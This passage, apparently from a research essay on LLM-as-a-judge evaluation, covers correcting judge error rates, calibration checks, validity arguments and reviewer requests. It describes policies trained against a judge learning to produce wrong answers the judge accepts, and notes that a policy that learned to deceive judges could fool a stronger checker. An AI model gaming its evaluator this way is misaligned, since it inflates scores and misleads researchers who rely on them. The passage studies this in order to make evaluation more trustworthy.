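With the human labels alone, the model would need a failure rate of 17.9% or lower to pass, so the 10,000 verdicts raise the limit by less than one percentage point. If the testers knew the judge's error rates exactly, 24.1% would be low enough. Most of the judge's potential value is lost because 100 labels are too few to measure its errors well.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gets somewhat more accurate estimates from a small human-labelled sample by limiting the judge's error rates to a range that the labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other corrections. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and treating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The method assumes that the human-labelled answers and the rest come from the same model.

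Measuring a judge's errors on one model and using them to correct another's score can save money, but it can also make a comparison of the two models less accurate than the raw verdicts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example using biology questions with known answers, on which Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

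The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's: the gap between its true and false positive rates was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points. No correction gave a trustworthy number with a judge this poor.

### Why the correction breaks after training

The formula can still hold when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, but only if the judge's verdict depends solely on whether an answer is right. Training against the judge undermines this condition because the policy learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts.

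In the earlier example, suppose that training leaves the policy's true accuracy at 50% but raises the judge's FPR on its answers from 0.3 to 0.7. The judge now accepts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80% of answers. With the old error rates, the corrected score is (0.80 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 83%. The raw score was 30 points too high, and the correction makes it 33 points too high. In general, this error is

(rise in FPR) × (1 − true rate) / (old TPR − old FPR)

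so the correction exaggerates the exploit most when the judge was poor to begin with. A corrected score above 100% would be a warning sign, but the error can be large without going that far.

Real judges seem to change in this way. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's exploitation rate rose during training, so error rates measured beforehand would have been out of date.

The remedy is to label a new sample from each trained policy. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, make this a routine check. They learn how a cheap judge's scores relate to a stronger judge's on one model's answers, then test whether the relation holds on a small sample of another model's answers. In their experiment with 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, it held for three variants but failed for a model set up to be unhelpful, whose quality was 0.31 lower than the calibrated score predicted.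 When the relation fails, a team can recalibrate or decline to publish a score.

With stronger labels on only 5% of the answers, the method ordered pairs of models correctly 99% of the time and cost a fourteenth as much as full labelling. The usual 95% confidence intervals around the raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. But the "true" labels came from GPT-5 rather than people, and the unhelpful model was an easy case. A policy that has learned to deceive judges might also fool GPT-5 and pass the check.

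Calibration can also be wrong for a new subject even when nobody has optimised against the judge. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines this problem separately.

### A written argument from score to claim

A corrected score can still fail to measure what a paper claims it measures. A validity argument sets out each step from the score to the claim, so that readers can see which steps have evidence. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the key.

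A review of 445 benchmarks found that 78.2% defined the phenomenon they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 35.2% included a comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena. These percentages are approximate. Agreement on the 46 papers that were reviewed twice was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

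Papers that use an existing benchmark to promote a training method need further steps. Suppose a new loss raises the win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto from 30% to 36%, and the paper claims that it makes chatbots more helpful:

| Step | Evidence for it | Without this evidence, the paper can claim only that |
|---|---|---|
| The gain is more than luck | repeated training runs, number of settings tried | one model scored higher once |
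| The new loss caused it | equal tuning for the baseline, same prompt format | one training recipe beat another |
| The judge's preferences match people's | human ratings of both models' answers | this judge prefers the new model |
| The prompts resemble users' requests | results on requests from elsewhere | people prefer its answers to these mostly technical prompts |
| Preferred answers help people more | success at real tasks, ground-truth tests | people prefer its answers |

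Such a table is easy to write, but collecting the evidence may take a lot of work. Authors can also fill it with weak evidence. Bean and colleagues counted even an author's suggestion that a design better captured users' intentions as evidence of validity, so the 53.4% of articles with some such evidence include weak cases.

### What reviewers could ask for

Much of the evidence in the first two rows is information that authors already have. Reviewers could ask for:

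- the exact version of the judge and its prompt, since changing the judge once doubled a model's Arena-Hard-Auto score
- the number of settings and checkpoints tried, so that readers can estimate the selection effect
- the number of settings tried for each baseline
- confidence intervals, with a statement of whether they cover the choice of prompts, repeated judging, the human labels and repeated training
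- the judge's true- and false-positive rates for each model, if the paper corrects its scores
- a result on at least one measure that nobody used for training or selection

The item on error rates comes from Fiedler's checklist, which also covers confidence intervals. If the judge is poor or unstable, Fiedler advises authors to weaken their claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

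Reviewers can't easily check how many settings a team tried. Automatic logs would help, and so would registering the main comparison in advance, as Zhang did in the study of leaky software tests. With either measure, a team could still run earlier trials and not report them.

### Objections to these remedies

The most practical objection to checking scores against human labels is cost. A group that compares twenty training runs can't label 200 answers from each, and PPI++ with a mediocre judge gives an interval only a fifth narrower than human labels alone. But most of those runs never appear in a paper's main claim. Landesberg and Narayan suggest postponing the check during exploratory work and doing it when a decision matters or the models are close. A small group can use a cheap judge to discard bad runs and pay for human labels only on the final model and its baseline.

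Many open-ended tasks pose a harder problem because they have no correct answer. The correction formula needs a true label, and two experts may reasonably disagree about which letter of condolence is better. Researchers can still give the judge answers with known faults and check whether it marks them down. Chang and colleagues tested a judge with confident but wrong justifications as well as short, correct ones. Such a test can reveal a fault in the judge, but it can't prove that the judge measures quality. Researchers can also state whose preferences they measured and claim no more than that.

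Human evaluation has flaws too. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in language research that found inconsistent definitions and vague instructions. They also point out that when raters are very uncertain, an LLM judge's correlation with them can look better than it should. In the summarisation benchmark mentioned earlier, people compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies validated LLM judges against those ratings but had the judges score summaries one at a time, from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100.

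Errors in human labels carry over into the correction. If a model is right 80% of the time and people mislabel 10% of its answers at random, a perfect judge appears to make mistakes, and the formula would change the judge's accurate score of 80% to 74%. Having several people label each answer reduces random errors, and publishing how often they agree shows how much doubt remains. Adding raters doesn't help with a preference that most people share, such as one for longer answers. For that, researchers need an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text, such as whether users completed their task.
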